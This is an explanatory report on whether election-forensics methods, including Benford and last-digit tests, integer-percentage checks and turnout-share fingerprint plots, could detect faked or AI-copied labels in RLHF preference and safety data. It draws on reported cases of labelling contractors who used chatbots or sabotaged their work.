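# Using election forensics to detect fraudulent or automated labels in human preference data

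## How preference and safety labels are made, and how they are faked

Human preference data record what people think of an AI model's answers. Companies that build large language models pay raters, who may be crowdworkers or specialist contractors, to label text. A preference label records which answer to a question the rater thinks is better, or the score they give a single answer. A safety label records whether the rater judges a piece of text to be harmful. Developers train and test their models on both kinds of label. Some raters have a chatbot or a script answer for them, even though the developers are paying for a person's judgement.

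Election forensics is a family of statistical tests for fraud that use only an election's reported results. Researchers might apply these tests to label data because in both settings they have many small reports (from polling stations or raters), have no correct answers to check them against, and suspect that someone has tampered with some of them.

### From a label to a trained model

Most labels reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the process into four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs. Where several raters ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then uses the results to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs more often. Some related methods,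 such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train on the labels directly.

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrate the scoring step with an item from PRISM, a public preference dataset. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. The reward model has to learn scores that make choices like this one likely, and the usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model:

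P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives about 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the standard version, every choice carries the same weight, whether the rater thought about it for two minutes or clicked at random.

Safety labels can train a reward model in the same way, with harmlessness as the criterion. Developers also use them to train filters that block harmful text and to test finished models. They usually want a clean split between safe and unsafe examples. Taylor, Homan and Serapio-García (2023) object in *DICES Dataset* that this split hides real disagreement, because what counts as safe depends on social and cultural setting. Their dataset of rated chatbot conversations keeps the distribution of votes on each conversation.

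### What one row holds

DICES is a good place to see the raw material. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists its fields. Each row has a number for the rater, a number for the conversation, and an answer to each safety question from three options. It also gives the collection period and some facts about the rater, such as age group and education. The smaller of the two versions adds the milliseconds spent on each question, which the larger one lacks. A stripped-down equivalent for preference labels might look like this (the values are invented):

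| Rater | Item | Label | Time taken | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 4021 | A much better | 94 s | 3 |
| 17 | 4022 | B slightly better | 61 s | 3 |
| 52 | 4021 | A slightly better | 8 s | 3 |

A label here is a bounded response, meaning a choice from fixed options or a rating on a numeric scale. Some jobs also require writing. According to internal documents described in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), contractors for OpenAI read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. A suspicious reviewer can examine the summary and critique, but can learn almost nothing from a click. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) consider ordinary AI-text detectors unsuitable for multiple-choice labels because the detectors rely on features of writing that those labels lack.

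Usually only a few raters judge each item. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compares three open datasets. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data hold 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt, and do not break the labels down by rater. PRISM also has one rater per prompt, and its median rater made only 19 comparisons. Community Alignment, the team's own dataset, has more than 233,000 comparisons and includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) has three to five raters per item and keeps the three who agree most. In the smaller version of DICES, by contrast, all 123 raters judged all 350 conversations. DICES also includes an expert's safety verdict, so not every safety dataset entirely lacks an answer key.

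### The contractors who used AI

In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. The article, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), relied on internal documents and on three anonymous contractors who worked on various OpenAI projects. According to one document, more than ten thousand people worked on such projects. Two of the contractors said that people had been dismissed for this, and one said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught." Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

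Two of the contractors had worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI training. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. OpenAI declined to comment, according to the excerpt of 404 Media's report in Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

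The instructions to reviewers, the contractors who check other contractors' work, are the most useful part for anyone designing a test. One document forbids reviewers to use AI detection tools such as GPTZero, which it calls unreliable. It also tells them not to explain their suspicions to the person under review, who could then hide better, and adds, "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." Reviewers look for signs including repetitive words, AI-style punctuation such as em dashes, and very fast work.

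None of this shows what share of raters cheat. "Tons" out of thousands could be 1% or 20%, and the number dismissed includes only those who were caught. Two of the three signs appear only in free text. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks whichever one it recommends shows only the remaining sign, speed, and can hide it by waiting before clicking.

A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst answer, to sabotage the training. They doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating the same kind of material.

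An earlier case involved Scale AI, a large labelling company, and its work for Google. In *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, Landymore retells a report by *Inc.* magazine, based on internal documents, that contributors flooded one project with gibberish, wrong information and GPT-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. Some who were caught came back by using a VPN to disguise their location. Supervisors were told to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a detection tool of the kind that the later OpenAI instructions rule out. Scale AI said the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything.

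Pay and deadlines probably explain some of the temptation to fake labels. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of the workers with a set time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models when a task involves producing text, but this figure may not apply to tasks done by clicking.

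### What each kind of fake would leave behind

Suppose an investigator has only the rater, item and label columns. The traces below are inferences from how each method works, not measurements.

Always choosing the same option is the easiest kind of faking to spot. If the software shuffles which answer appears as A, an honest rater should pick A about half the time, and twenty As in twenty tries would come up by chance about once in a million. Repetition is harder to interpret in safety labels, because most of a batch may be harmless, and then a long run of "safe" is correct.

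The same shuffling can hide random clicking. Someone who flips a coin between two answers also picks A half the time, so a tally of As and Bs looks normal. The labels have no connection to the answers, but an investigator who doesn't read the answers can only see this by comparing the labels with other raters' labels on the same items. On a five-point scale, the tally is a little more informative, since a random clicker may choose "about the same" or "much better" more often than honest raters do.

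A scripted label comes from a program that follows a fixed or random rule without judging the item. A crude rule, such as alternating A and B, produces far too many switches. A rule such as "pick the longer answer" leaves no pattern in the sequence of As and Bs, and its labels match those of honest raters whenever those raters prefer the longer answer.

AI-copied labels, which a language model produced and a rater submitted as their own, are even harder to detect because they may be sensible. Zhang, Pang and colleagues model the ordinary cheating rater as a mixture: with some probability the rater reports their own judgement, and otherwise they report noise or a model's output. Copying should produce unusually high agreement with that model, and with other raters who copied from it or a similar one. The effect is easier to see when a rater copies more often. Suppose an honest rater agrees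 with a certain chatbot on 65% of items. Someone who copies it on half of their items would agree on 82.5%, while someone who copies it on a tenth would agree on 68.5%. The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and over that many items chance alone moves the agreement rate by about six points either way. An honest rater with conventional tastes may also agree with the chatbot as often as a copier does.

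A more devious rater could label the item first and then combine that label with the model's, for example by reporting "harmful" if either label is "harmful". Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider this impractical and closer to malice than to laziness. They also warn that catching every kind of cheating may require substantial checking against known answers.

When an account is shared or sold, someone other than the registered worker may be producing the labels. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* answered Facebook advertisements for accounts at Outlier, a labelling platform owned by Scale AI. One seller took $100 from them in two instalments, asked for $50 more and never delivered an account. Workers in Kenya described using Canadian or Italian accounts through residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from a home in another country. One of them said he kept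 half of the earnings. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts. A sudden shift in an account's rating habits might be a sign that someone else has started using it, and unusually similar habits in two accounts might be a sign that one person is using both. The person using the account may still do the job properly, but their judgements are unsuitable if the developer wanted to know what Canadians think.

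Deliberate sabotage should stand out if someone else rated the same items, but when each prompt has only one rater, a saboteur's labels look like anyone else's. A person who always picks the worse answer will disagree with careful raters far more often than someone choosing at random. Mixing in random choices, as the contractor in Cox did, moves the disagreement rate back towards chance.

The time column is of limited help in detecting faked labels. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked the words raters moved their mouse over, notes that a rater can reasonably decide after viewing little of the text, for instance when one answer is far too long.

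### Null models, flags and errors

Any test for faked labels starts from a null model, a description of what the data would look like if nobody cheated. The test flags any rater, batch or polling station whose data depart too far from that model. A flag means that the data look anomalous, and fraud is only one possible reason.

Suppose we score ten raters, two of whom cheat, by how often each agrees with the others. The eight honest raters score 81, 78, 74, 72, 70, 66, 57 and 52%, and the two cheats score 64 and 49%. Under the null model, honest raters agree at least 60% of the time, so the test flags the three raters who score below 60%, two of them honest and one a cheat.

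- Sensitivity is the share of cheats that the test flags: 1 of 2, or 50%.
- The two honest raters with flags are false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of honest raters flagged: 2 of 8, or 25%.
- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real cheat: 1 of 3, or 33%.

Lowering the cut-off to 50% would clear both honest raters and still catch one cheat, so these figures depend on the cut-off as well as the test. AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, is the chance that a randomly chosen honest rater scores above a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The honest rater scores higher in 14 of the 16 pairs here, so the AUC is 0.875.

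The 60% line was made up, and finding the real one is hard because honest raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 answer pairs with four raters each. In about 39% of the pairs, the raters disagreed about which answer was better, even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. Raters are also inconsistent with themselves. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated their comparisons after three days, they preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 cases. That's a small sample, but a null model that treats inconsistency as a sign of cheating would clearly mistake honest raters for cheats.

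Coyne adds that whether to expect agreement depends on the raters' role. A dissenter is probably making a mistake if raters are meant to apply the developer's rules, but if they are meant to represent public opinion, dissent is part of what the developer is paying to learn.

An investigator cannot simply learn what honest work looks like from published data, because filtering may already have removed raters who often disagree with others. *HelpSteer2* (2024) removed the work of people who consistently had low agreement with others as part of its quality control, and its rounds of filtering excluded about half of all annotations. A null model built on the remaining half would underestimate ordinary disagreement and flag honest raters for it.

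## The case for election tests: digits and round numbers

A null model learned from past data inherits whatever was wrong with those data. Proponents of digit tests try to avoid this by deriving from arithmetic what honest results should look like. Counting ballots produces regularities in the digits of the reported numbers that nobody intends and few people know about. An official who invents a result has to invent its digits, and people are bad at making up digits that show these regularities.

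Beber and Scacco (2012), in *What the Numbers Say*, collect the evidence for that last claim. In one experiment, 458 university students each wrote down 25 random digits. About 70% of them never wrote the same digit twice in a row, which would happen only 8% of the time with a random number generator. Across several experiments, people favoured 1, 2 and 3, and paying them to randomise well did not eliminate their biases. The evidence also includes three research fraud investigations by the US Office of Research Integrity, in which the last digits of suspect data were unevenly distributed, while comparable data from the same cases looked normal. All three researchers admitted wrongdoing, though one later withdrew the admission.

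Investigators can also run the tests with only the list of returns, without a census, opinion polls or results from earlier elections. Beber and Scacco designed theirs for places like Nigeria, where little of that information was available or reliable.

### The second digit of a vote count

The oldest of these tests comes from Benford's law, which describes how often each digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. For example, if $100 doubles every year, its value starts with a 1 for twelve months, a 2 for about seven and a 3 for about five. Under the law, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% with 9.

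The first digits of vote counts are a poor place to look for this pattern. If two evenly matched candidates compete in districts of 100 to 1,000 voters, the most common first digits are 4, 5 and 6. Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, proposed using the second digit instead. In the abstract of his 2006 paper, reproduced in the blog post *Benford’s Law and election outcomes* (2006), he recommends the test for precinct counts but not for counts from individual voting machines.

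For the second digit, the law gives

P(d) = Σ log₁₀(1 + 1/(10k + d)), summed over k = 1 to 9

Each k is a possible first digit. To find how often the second digit is 0, for example, we add up the probabilities that a number starts with 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. The results fall from 12% for 0 to 8.5% for 9. The last column below uses an invented set of 1,000 precinct counts.

| Second digit | Probability | Expected in 1,000 counts | Observed (invented) |
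|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 120 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 114 | 114 |
| 2 | 0.109 | 109 | 109 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 104 | 104 |
| 4 | 0.100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 97 | 97 |
| 6 | 0.093 | 93 | 93 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 0.088 | 88 | 88 |
| 9 | 0.085 | 85 | 55 |

The chi-square statistic compares the last two columns. To calculate it, the investigator squares the gap for each digit, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. Here the zeros contribute 7.5 and the nines 10.6, for a total of about 18. *Election Forensics* (Lacasa and Fernández-Gracia, 2018) gives the critical value as 16.919. If the data followed the law, the statistic would exceed that value only 5% of the time, so the test flags this election.

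With the same percentages in 500 precincts, the statistic would be about 9 and the test would flag nothing. But in big elections, tiny departures from the law too easily become statistically significant. Pericchi and Torres (2011), in *Quick Anomaly Detection by the Newcomb-Benford Law*, also warn against reading a 5% result as a 95% chance that something is wrong. If the data were equally likely beforehand to follow the law or not, a result at exactly the 5% level still leaves at least a 29% chance that they follow it.

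Pericchi and Torres use a theorem by the mathematician Theodore Hill to explain why honest vote counts should follow Benford's law. Hill proved that if numbers come from an unbiased mixture of many different populations, their digits approach the law as the mixing increases. An electorate is plausibly such a mixture. Pericchi and Torres also adjust the law for small polling units. With a cap of 800 votes, the expected share of counts beginning with 9 drops from 4.6% to 0.5%, but the second-digit probabilities hardly change. In their data from the United States, Puerto Rico and Venezuela, they found compelling evidence against the second-digit law only in the electronic voting units of Venezuela's 2004 recall referendum.

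Nobody has settled whether the referendum was fraudulent, so it can't show that a fraud test works. Jiménez (2011), in *Forensic Analysis of the Venezuelan Recall Referendum*, describes several expert reports that reached opposite conclusions. His own analysis of the vote counts found irregularities that favoured the winning side.

### A mistaken rule about when the law applies

*A Widespread Error in the Use of Benford's Law* (Hill, 2020) proves that data spanning only one order of magnitude, a factor of ten, can follow Benford's law. This disproves the common rule of thumb that the law is relevant only to data spanning several orders of magnitude. Fact-checkers repeated the rule in 2020, when the law featured in claims of fraud in the US presidential election.

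Benford's law holds for 100 × 10^U when U is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The result always lies between 100 and 1,000. It begins with 1 when it is below 200, which happens when U is below log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. The chance of that is 30.1%, as the law requires, and the other digits work out the same way. Numbers picked evenly between 100 and 1,000 have the same range but don't follow the law, because each first digit turns up about 11% of the time.

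Hill and Arno Berger had already refuted the reverse claim, that any smooth and widely spread distribution will be close to Benford's law. Data that span less than a factor of ten cannot follow the law exactly, but data with a wider range may or may not follow it. The fact-checkers were still right that a departure from the law doesn't prove fraud, although this reason was wrong. Anyone who applies the test to votes needs an argument about how votes arise.

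### Do fair elections follow Benford's law?

In *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011) complained mainly about the lack of such an argument. They wrote that no theory showed that fair elections produce Benford digits or that fraud disturbs them. Fraud might even improve the fit, because many local officials cheating in their own ways would add more randomness to the mixture.

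The researchers tested the idea on simulated elections. Each election had 1,000 districts, and voters chose whichever of two candidates was closer to their own positions on two issues. To simulate fraud, they moved between 0% and 30% of the loser's votes in each district to the winner. They then checked whether the average second digit of each candidate's vote counts differed significantly from 4.187, the average under Benford's law.

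| Simulated districts | Clean results flagged (false alarm rate) | Fraudulent results flagged (sensitivity) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sizes | 80 of 102 (78%) | 72 of 102 (71%) |
| Varying sizes | 57 of 170 (34%) | 68 of 170 (40%) |
| Varying sizes, averaging 1,000 voters | 26 of 70 (37%) | 31 of 70 (44%) |

The last row is a subset of the one above it. A useful test would have a small number in the middle column and a large number in the right column. When the districts were identical, the test flagged clean results more often than fraudulent ones.

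Deckert and colleagues found similar results in real elections. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the fraudulent presidential runoff of November 2004, and a much cleaner rerun followed in December. The average second digit of the turnout figures was 4.22 in November and 4.39 in December, so the cleaner vote looked more suspicious. Two of the three researchers had earlier concluded that officials in the Donetsk region moved at least 100,000 votes from the larger Party of Regions to the Socialists in 2007. Stolen votes made up as much as 80% of the Socialist total. Yet the Socialists' average second digit was 4.08, close to the Benford value, while the Party of Regions' was 3.66.

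Mebane (2011), in *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"*, conceded his critics' central point, that an average that differs from 4.187 is not evidence of fraud, but rejected the way they had reached it. Their simulation used normal distributions, whose second digits don't generally follow Benford's law, so the test was bound to fail. They had not shown that the simulated digits resembled those of any real election. Some of their simulated precincts had 10,000 or 20,000 voters, far more than real ones, and the 2004 Ukrainian figures were for whole counties.

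The complaint about size is fair, but the test performed just as poorly in simulated districts averaging 1,000 voters, and the Donetsk figures came from precincts. The complaint about normal distributions is stronger, but it also shows a weakness in the null model. If one ordinary way of simulating votes breaks the pattern, an investigator who uses the test has to know that real votes arise in some other way.

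Mebane had found large and persistent departures from 4.187 in Los Angeles in 2000 and 2004, where no reasonable person suspected massive fraud. To address this, he proposed working out what second digits to expect when voters act strategically, for example when supporters of a hopeless candidate switch to a stronger one. This might explain the departures, but the test would then require a good understanding of each contest, and much of its appeal was that it needed only the vote counts. Mebane himself called its usefulness an open question.

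### The last digit

Beber and Scacco's test needs much less theory. Suppose a party wins 274 votes at a polling station. The 2 reflects the party's popularity and the size of the station, but the 4 could as easily have been a 3 or an 8. Under the null model, each last digit from 0 to 9 should therefore appear in 10% of counts. The test uses the same chi-square comparison as the Benford test, but with equal expected numbers for all ten digits.

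Beber and Scacco prove that the last digits of counts occur about equally often for a broad class of distributions, and their simulations show where this rule fails. For the rule to hold, the counts must not cluster within a very narrow range. As a rough guide, their standard deviation should be at least 10, which is impossible for ratings on a five-point scale. There also should not be many one- or two-digit counts, as there would be for minor candidates or tiny polling stations. Finally, the rule requires that honest officials don't round the counts.

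The test showed no sign of fraud in Sweden's 2002 election, where nobody suspected any. Each last digit appeared about equally often across nearly 6,000 wards. Beber and Scacco also examined handwritten result sheets from the 204 wards of Plateau state, Nigeria, for the 2003 presidential election, in which observers had documented widespread fraud. Last digits were significantly uneven in all four columns they examined, including the votes for each of the two main parties. When they tested each ward separately, nearly three times as many wards had suspicious digits as would be expected by chance.

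Most of the imbalance, however, came from too many zeros. The laboratory subjects had usually avoided zero, and tired officials might have rounded. Without the counts that ended in zero, the remaining digits were no longer significantly uneven. Beber and Scacco had also expected, based on the psychology, that faked counts would end in too few repeated pairs, such as 44, but the Nigerian counts had, if anything, too many.

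They give two main reasons to doubt that the zeros came from innocent rounding. First, if officials had rounded the total at each polling station, the party votes would often have failed to add up to it, yet wards with suspicious digits had no more addition errors than others. Perhaps cheats chose a round total and then made up party votes to match it. Second, Senegal's 2000 election, widely thought clean, had no surplus of zeros, while its controversial 2007 election did. If West African officials habitually rounded, the surplus should have appeared in both years.

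The addition check is clever and fairly persuasive. Senegal is weaker evidence, because regional observers called the 2007 vote "sufficiently free and transparent" despite some serious incidents. The test detects only vote counts that people made up entirely in their heads. It would miss counts from a random number generator, and it may miss a genuine count to which an official added exactly 100 votes, because the last digit would stay the same.

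### Whole-number percentages

Some officials may care more about a percentage than a count. If a superior expects 70% turnout, an official might work backwards from that figure. At a polling station with 974 registered voters, this means reporting 682 ballots, which doesn't look like a round number.

In *Integer percentages as electoral falsification fingerprints*, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov (2014) looked for this habit in seven Russian federal elections from 2000 to 2012, each with about 95,000 polling stations. They counted the stations where turnout or the winner's vote share was within 0.05 percentage points of a whole number. By a rough calculation, each figure has a one-in-ten chance of being that close, so about 19% of stations should have at least one such figure by chance (1 − 0.9² = 0.19).

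In small stations the arithmetic is less tidy. With exactly 100 registered voters, every possible turnout is a whole percentage. Kobak and colleagues therefore excluded stations with fewer than 100 voters and simulated the rest:

1. Take a station's number of registered voters and its reported turnout, say 1,000 voters and 60%.
2. Let each simulated voter turn out with a 60% chance, independently of the others. The simulated turnout will typically miss 60% by a point or two.
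3. Simulate the winner's votes in the same way.
4. Repeat this for every station and count the whole-number results.
5. Run the whole simulation 10,000 times to see how much the count varies by chance.

The real counts fell within the simulated range in 2000 and 2003, but exceeded those in all 10,000 simulations in every election from 2004 on. The excess was around 1,000 stations in most years and nearly 2,000 in 2008, or about 1–2% of all stations.

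Further checks weigh against an innocent explanation. There was no excess at half percentages such as 70.5%. Removing the stations with round vote counts reduced the excess only slightly. Simulations produced no excess either, even when people voted in groups of up to ten to account for families voting together. Russian polling stations also record only counts on their paper forms, so officials have no percentage to round. Kobak and colleagues concluded that their findings "can hardly be explained differently but by a widespread election fraud."

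### Round fractions that arise by chance

The political scientist Arturas Rozenas, who studied the same pattern in vote shares, warned that honest elections also produce more round results than people expect. In a precinct of 1,000 voters, a party can win exactly 50% in 500 ways (one vote out of two, two out of four, and so on up to 500 out of 1,000), but exactly 63.9% in only one way, with 639 votes on full turnout. The effect is strong even in realistic cases. If each person has a 50% chance of voting and each voter has a 59% chance of supporting the party, a result of exactly 60% is about seven times as likely as exactly 59%. Spikes at round numbers in a graph of vote shares may therefore come from arithmetic rather than fraud.

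His resampled kernel density method estimates how large those spikes should be. The investigator first estimates how turnout and party support vary across precincts, using smooth curves without spikes because there is no reason for many places to have an underlying support of exactly 65%. The investigator then draws a turnout rate and a support rate for each precinct from these curves, simulates the votes and calculates the vote shares. After repeating this about 1,000 times, the investigator flags only the spikes in the real data that are taller than in every simulation. The surplus is used to estimate the share of precincts with faked round results.

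In Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, the tallest spike, at 50%, was within the normal range, but the spikes at 75%, 85% and several points above 90% were suspicious. Rozenas estimated that about 1% of precincts were suspicious, compared with 0.24% in 2003. His estimate for Canada's 2011 election, where he had no reason to suspect fraud, was 0.07%. He also tested the method on six simulated elections with known shares of faked precincts, and his estimates were close to the true shares.

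He then ran the digit tests on the same eleven sets of results. The second-digit test flagged all of them, including Canada and the clean simulation. The last-digit test flagged all four Russian elections and did not flag Canada, but it missed the fraud in the simulated elections. This is unsurprising because he had faked the vote shares in those simulations, and the last-digit test is designed to detect made-up counts.

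### Which null model is best grounded

The tests for round percentages have the best-grounded null model. They use the actual sizes of the polling stations to calculate how often round percentages would occur by chance, and their main assumptions are modest. Kobak and colleagues assume that voters decide independently, and their checks suggest that realistic departures from independence would not create an excess of round percentages. Rozenas assumes that support varies smoothly from place to place, which is hard to dispute.

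The case for the last-digit test is nearly as strong. Its mathematics is sound and it assumes even less about voters, but its null model fails if honest officials round their counts. In Nigeria, Beber and Scacco had to use other evidence to argue that this had not happened. The case for the second-digit test is much weaker, because nobody has shown that honest vote counts should have Benford digits, and Mebane agrees that the expected digits depend on the contest.

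A good null model reduces false alarms, but it doesn't make a test sensitive. The percentage tests miss an official who reports 73.4% instead of 70%, and Rozenas regards his 1% estimate as a lower bound on fraud in Russia. Behrens (2023) argues in *Statistical Detection of Systematic Election Irregularities* that no single method can serve as a gold standard, because the qualities researchers want from a test partly conflict. The case for the percentage tests also depends on local knowledge. If Russian officials had to write a turnout percentage on the form, some of the whole-number percentages might be honest rounding.

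## The case for election tests: turnout and vote share

Digit and percentage tests are designed to detect made-up numbers. If an official slips extra ballots into the box and then counts every ballot correctly, the results can pass all of those tests because the official hasn't made up any numbers. But the extra ballots raise both turnout and the winner's share of the vote.

A hypothetical polling station has 1,000 registered voters. Of these, 600 vote, including 300 for the eventual winner. The table shows what happens if an official adds 200 false ballots for the winner, switches 100 votes from other candidates to the winner, or does both.

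| | Ballots | Winner's votes | Turnout | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest result | 600 | 300 | 60% | 50% |
| 200 false ballots added | 800 | 500 | 80% | 62.5% |
| 100 votes switched | 600 | 400 | 60% | 66.7% |
| Both | 800 | 600 | 80% | 75% |

Adding false ballots raises turnout because each one looks like another person who voted, and it raises the winner's vote share because they are all for the same candidate. Switching votes from one candidate to another changes only the share.

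Many honest stations have a turnout of 80%, so the tests measure how votes vary with turnout across stations. *With a Little Help From the Crowd* (Koenig, 2024) describes one of the oldest, which researchers have used on Russian elections since the 1990s. Suppose half the voters in every part of a district support the winner. If 100 more people vote at one station than at another of the same size, the winner should get about 50 more votes there. If the 100 extra ballots were stuffed for the winner, the winner gets 100 more. A ratio of extra winner votes to extra ballots well above the winner's general level of support is therefore suspicious, provided the district is fairly uniform. If turnout is naturally higher in the winner's strongholds, the ratio rises without any fraud.

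A 2011 experiment in Moscow, which Koenig cites, helps with that problem. Enikolopov and colleagues found that the relationship between turnout and the winner's vote weakened when observers went to randomly chosen polling stations. Because the stations were chosen at random, differences between neighbourhoods are unlikely to explain the change.

### The fingerprint plot

A fingerprint plot shows this relationship for a whole country. It is a two-dimensional histogram of turnout against the winner's vote share, where colour shows how many polling stations had each combination. If turnout and support vary independently around typical values, the stations form a single round or oval cluster. Ballot stuffing moves some of them towards the corner where both figures are 100%.

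Klimek, Yegorov and colleagues (2012), in *It's not the voting that's democracy, it's the counting*, drew these plots for twelve elections in eleven countries. In Russia and Uganda, the main cluster was smeared towards the top right corner, and a second cluster appeared in the corner itself. In Russia's 2011 parliamentary election, every vote went to the ruling party, United Russia, in roughly 3,000 units near full turnout, which had more than two million registered voters between them.

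The plots for two of the other countries were also irregular. Canada's had two clusters with similar turnout but different levels of support for the winning Conservatives, who took 16.5% of the vote in Quebec and more than 40% in most other provinces. Finland's had a cluster that spread in two directions, which Klimek and colleagues attribute to campaigning around the True Finns, a populist party. Regional politics or a lively campaign can therefore produce an irregular plot, and an investigator needs a way to distinguish these from ballot stuffing.

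### Estimating how many stations cheated

Klimek and colleagues built a model with two main parameters. One is the share of stations with incremental fraud, where someone adds or switches a moderate number of votes. The other is the share with extreme fraud, where nearly everyone appears to have voted for the winner. The model simulates an election as follows:

1. Take a station's number of registered voters from the real data.
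2. Draw an honest turnout and an honest vote share from two bell curves. Each curve is centred on the most common value in the real results. Its width comes from stations below that value, because stuffing should mainly distort those above it.
3. With a probability equal to the first parameter, apply incremental fraud of a random intensity between 0 and 1.
4. With a probability equal to the second parameter, apply extreme fraud, with an intensity close to 1.
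5. Repeat for every station.

In a station with fraud, the winner receives

N × [av + x(1 − a) + x^α × a(1 − v)]

Here N is the number of registered voters, a is the honest turnout, v is the winner's honest share and x is the fraud intensity. The three terms are the winner's real votes, the votes added in the names of people who stayed at home, and the votes taken from opponents. The exponent α sets the balance between adding and taking. In the station above, an intensity of 0.5 adds votes in the names of half of the 400 non-voters. If α is 2, it also takes a quarter (0.5²) of the opponents' 300 votes. The winner then gets 300 + 200 + 75 = 575 of the 800 votes counted.

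To fit the model, the researchers tried every combination of the two fraud shares from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, along with a range of values for α. They chose the combination whose simulated distribution of vote shares best matched the actual distribution, repeated the search 100 times and averaged the results.

| Election | Stations with incremental fraud | Stations with extreme fraud |
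|---|---|---|
| Russia 2003 | 31% | 0.9% |
| Russia 2007 | 64% | 3.8% |
| Russia 2011 | 64% | 3.3% |
| Russia 2012 | 39% | 2.1% |
| Uganda | 49% | 1.1% |
| Switzerland | 0% | 0% |

Both estimates were zero or close to it in all nine comparison countries, including Canada and Finland. This is a better record than the second-digit test's, though nobody had an independent list of the polling stations where fraud occurred.

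The extreme fraud estimates are more convincing because thousands of stations are unlikely to report full turnout and a unanimous vote for innocent reasons. Klimek and colleagues acknowledge that the smear is less clear evidence of fraud, since a party that gets its supporters to the polls also raises both turnout and its own share. For Russia's 2003 election, the model estimates incremental fraud at almost a third of stations, but Kobak and colleagues found no excess of whole-number percentages that year. Officials may have stuffed ballots without aiming for round figures, or ordinary variation may have produced the model's estimate.

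### Turkey in 2017 and 2023

In April 2017, Turkish voters approved an executive presidency by 51.4% to 48.6%. International observers criticised the acceptance of unstamped ballots and police checks on voters at polling stations. In *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018*, Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues (2018) fitted the same model to data from 153,701 polling stations. They estimated that 11.4% of stations showed signs of incremental stuffing, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and found no sign of extreme stuffing.

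They also tested for intimidation, since intimidating voters should be easier in small polling stations with few witnesses. The test compares each station's turnout and vote share with the averages for its district, then checks whether both are unusually high in small stations. Some difference is normal, so the researchers used 21 trusted elections in ten countries to decide how much to allow. The smallest Turkish stations exceeded the limit, though by much less than those in Russia or Venezuela. The researchers concluded that the irregularities might have been just large enough to change the result from No to Yes, but stressed that this was not direct proof of fraud.

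The estimate of 11.4% is less certain than its published standard deviation suggests. A year earlier, the preprint *Election forensic analysis of the Turkish Constitutional Referendum 2017* (Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues, 2017) had put the figure at 5.8%. The later version matched the simulation to the whole fingerprint plot instead of the vote shares alone, and it listed fewer stations. The value of α also fell from 1.3 to 0.3, so the main kind of fraud in the fit changed from adding votes to taking them from opponents. The standard deviation measures only how much the best fit varied between runs, and leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of fitting method and from the model itself.

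The other tests in the 2018 paper found little sign of invented results, except for the second-digit test, which the data failed badly. Last digits were evenly spread, and Rozenas's method estimated that 0.03% of stations had faked round vote shares. Both results are consistent with ballot stuffing followed by an accurate count, but also with an honest election.

*Forensic analysis of the Turkey 2023 presidential election reveals extreme vote swings* (Klimek, Aykaç and Thurner, 2023) estimated that ballot stuffing affected 2.4% of units in the first round and 1.9% in the second. The standard deviations were 1.9 and 1.7 points, so neither estimate differed significantly from zero. This is reassuring, because it shows that the test can come back negative in a country where the same researchers had twice reported problems. But it doesn't show that the vote was clean, because nobody knows how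 much stuffing the test would miss. The paper also gave a figure of 8.5% for 2018, whereas the researchers' earlier paper had given 14.8% for that year's presidential vote.

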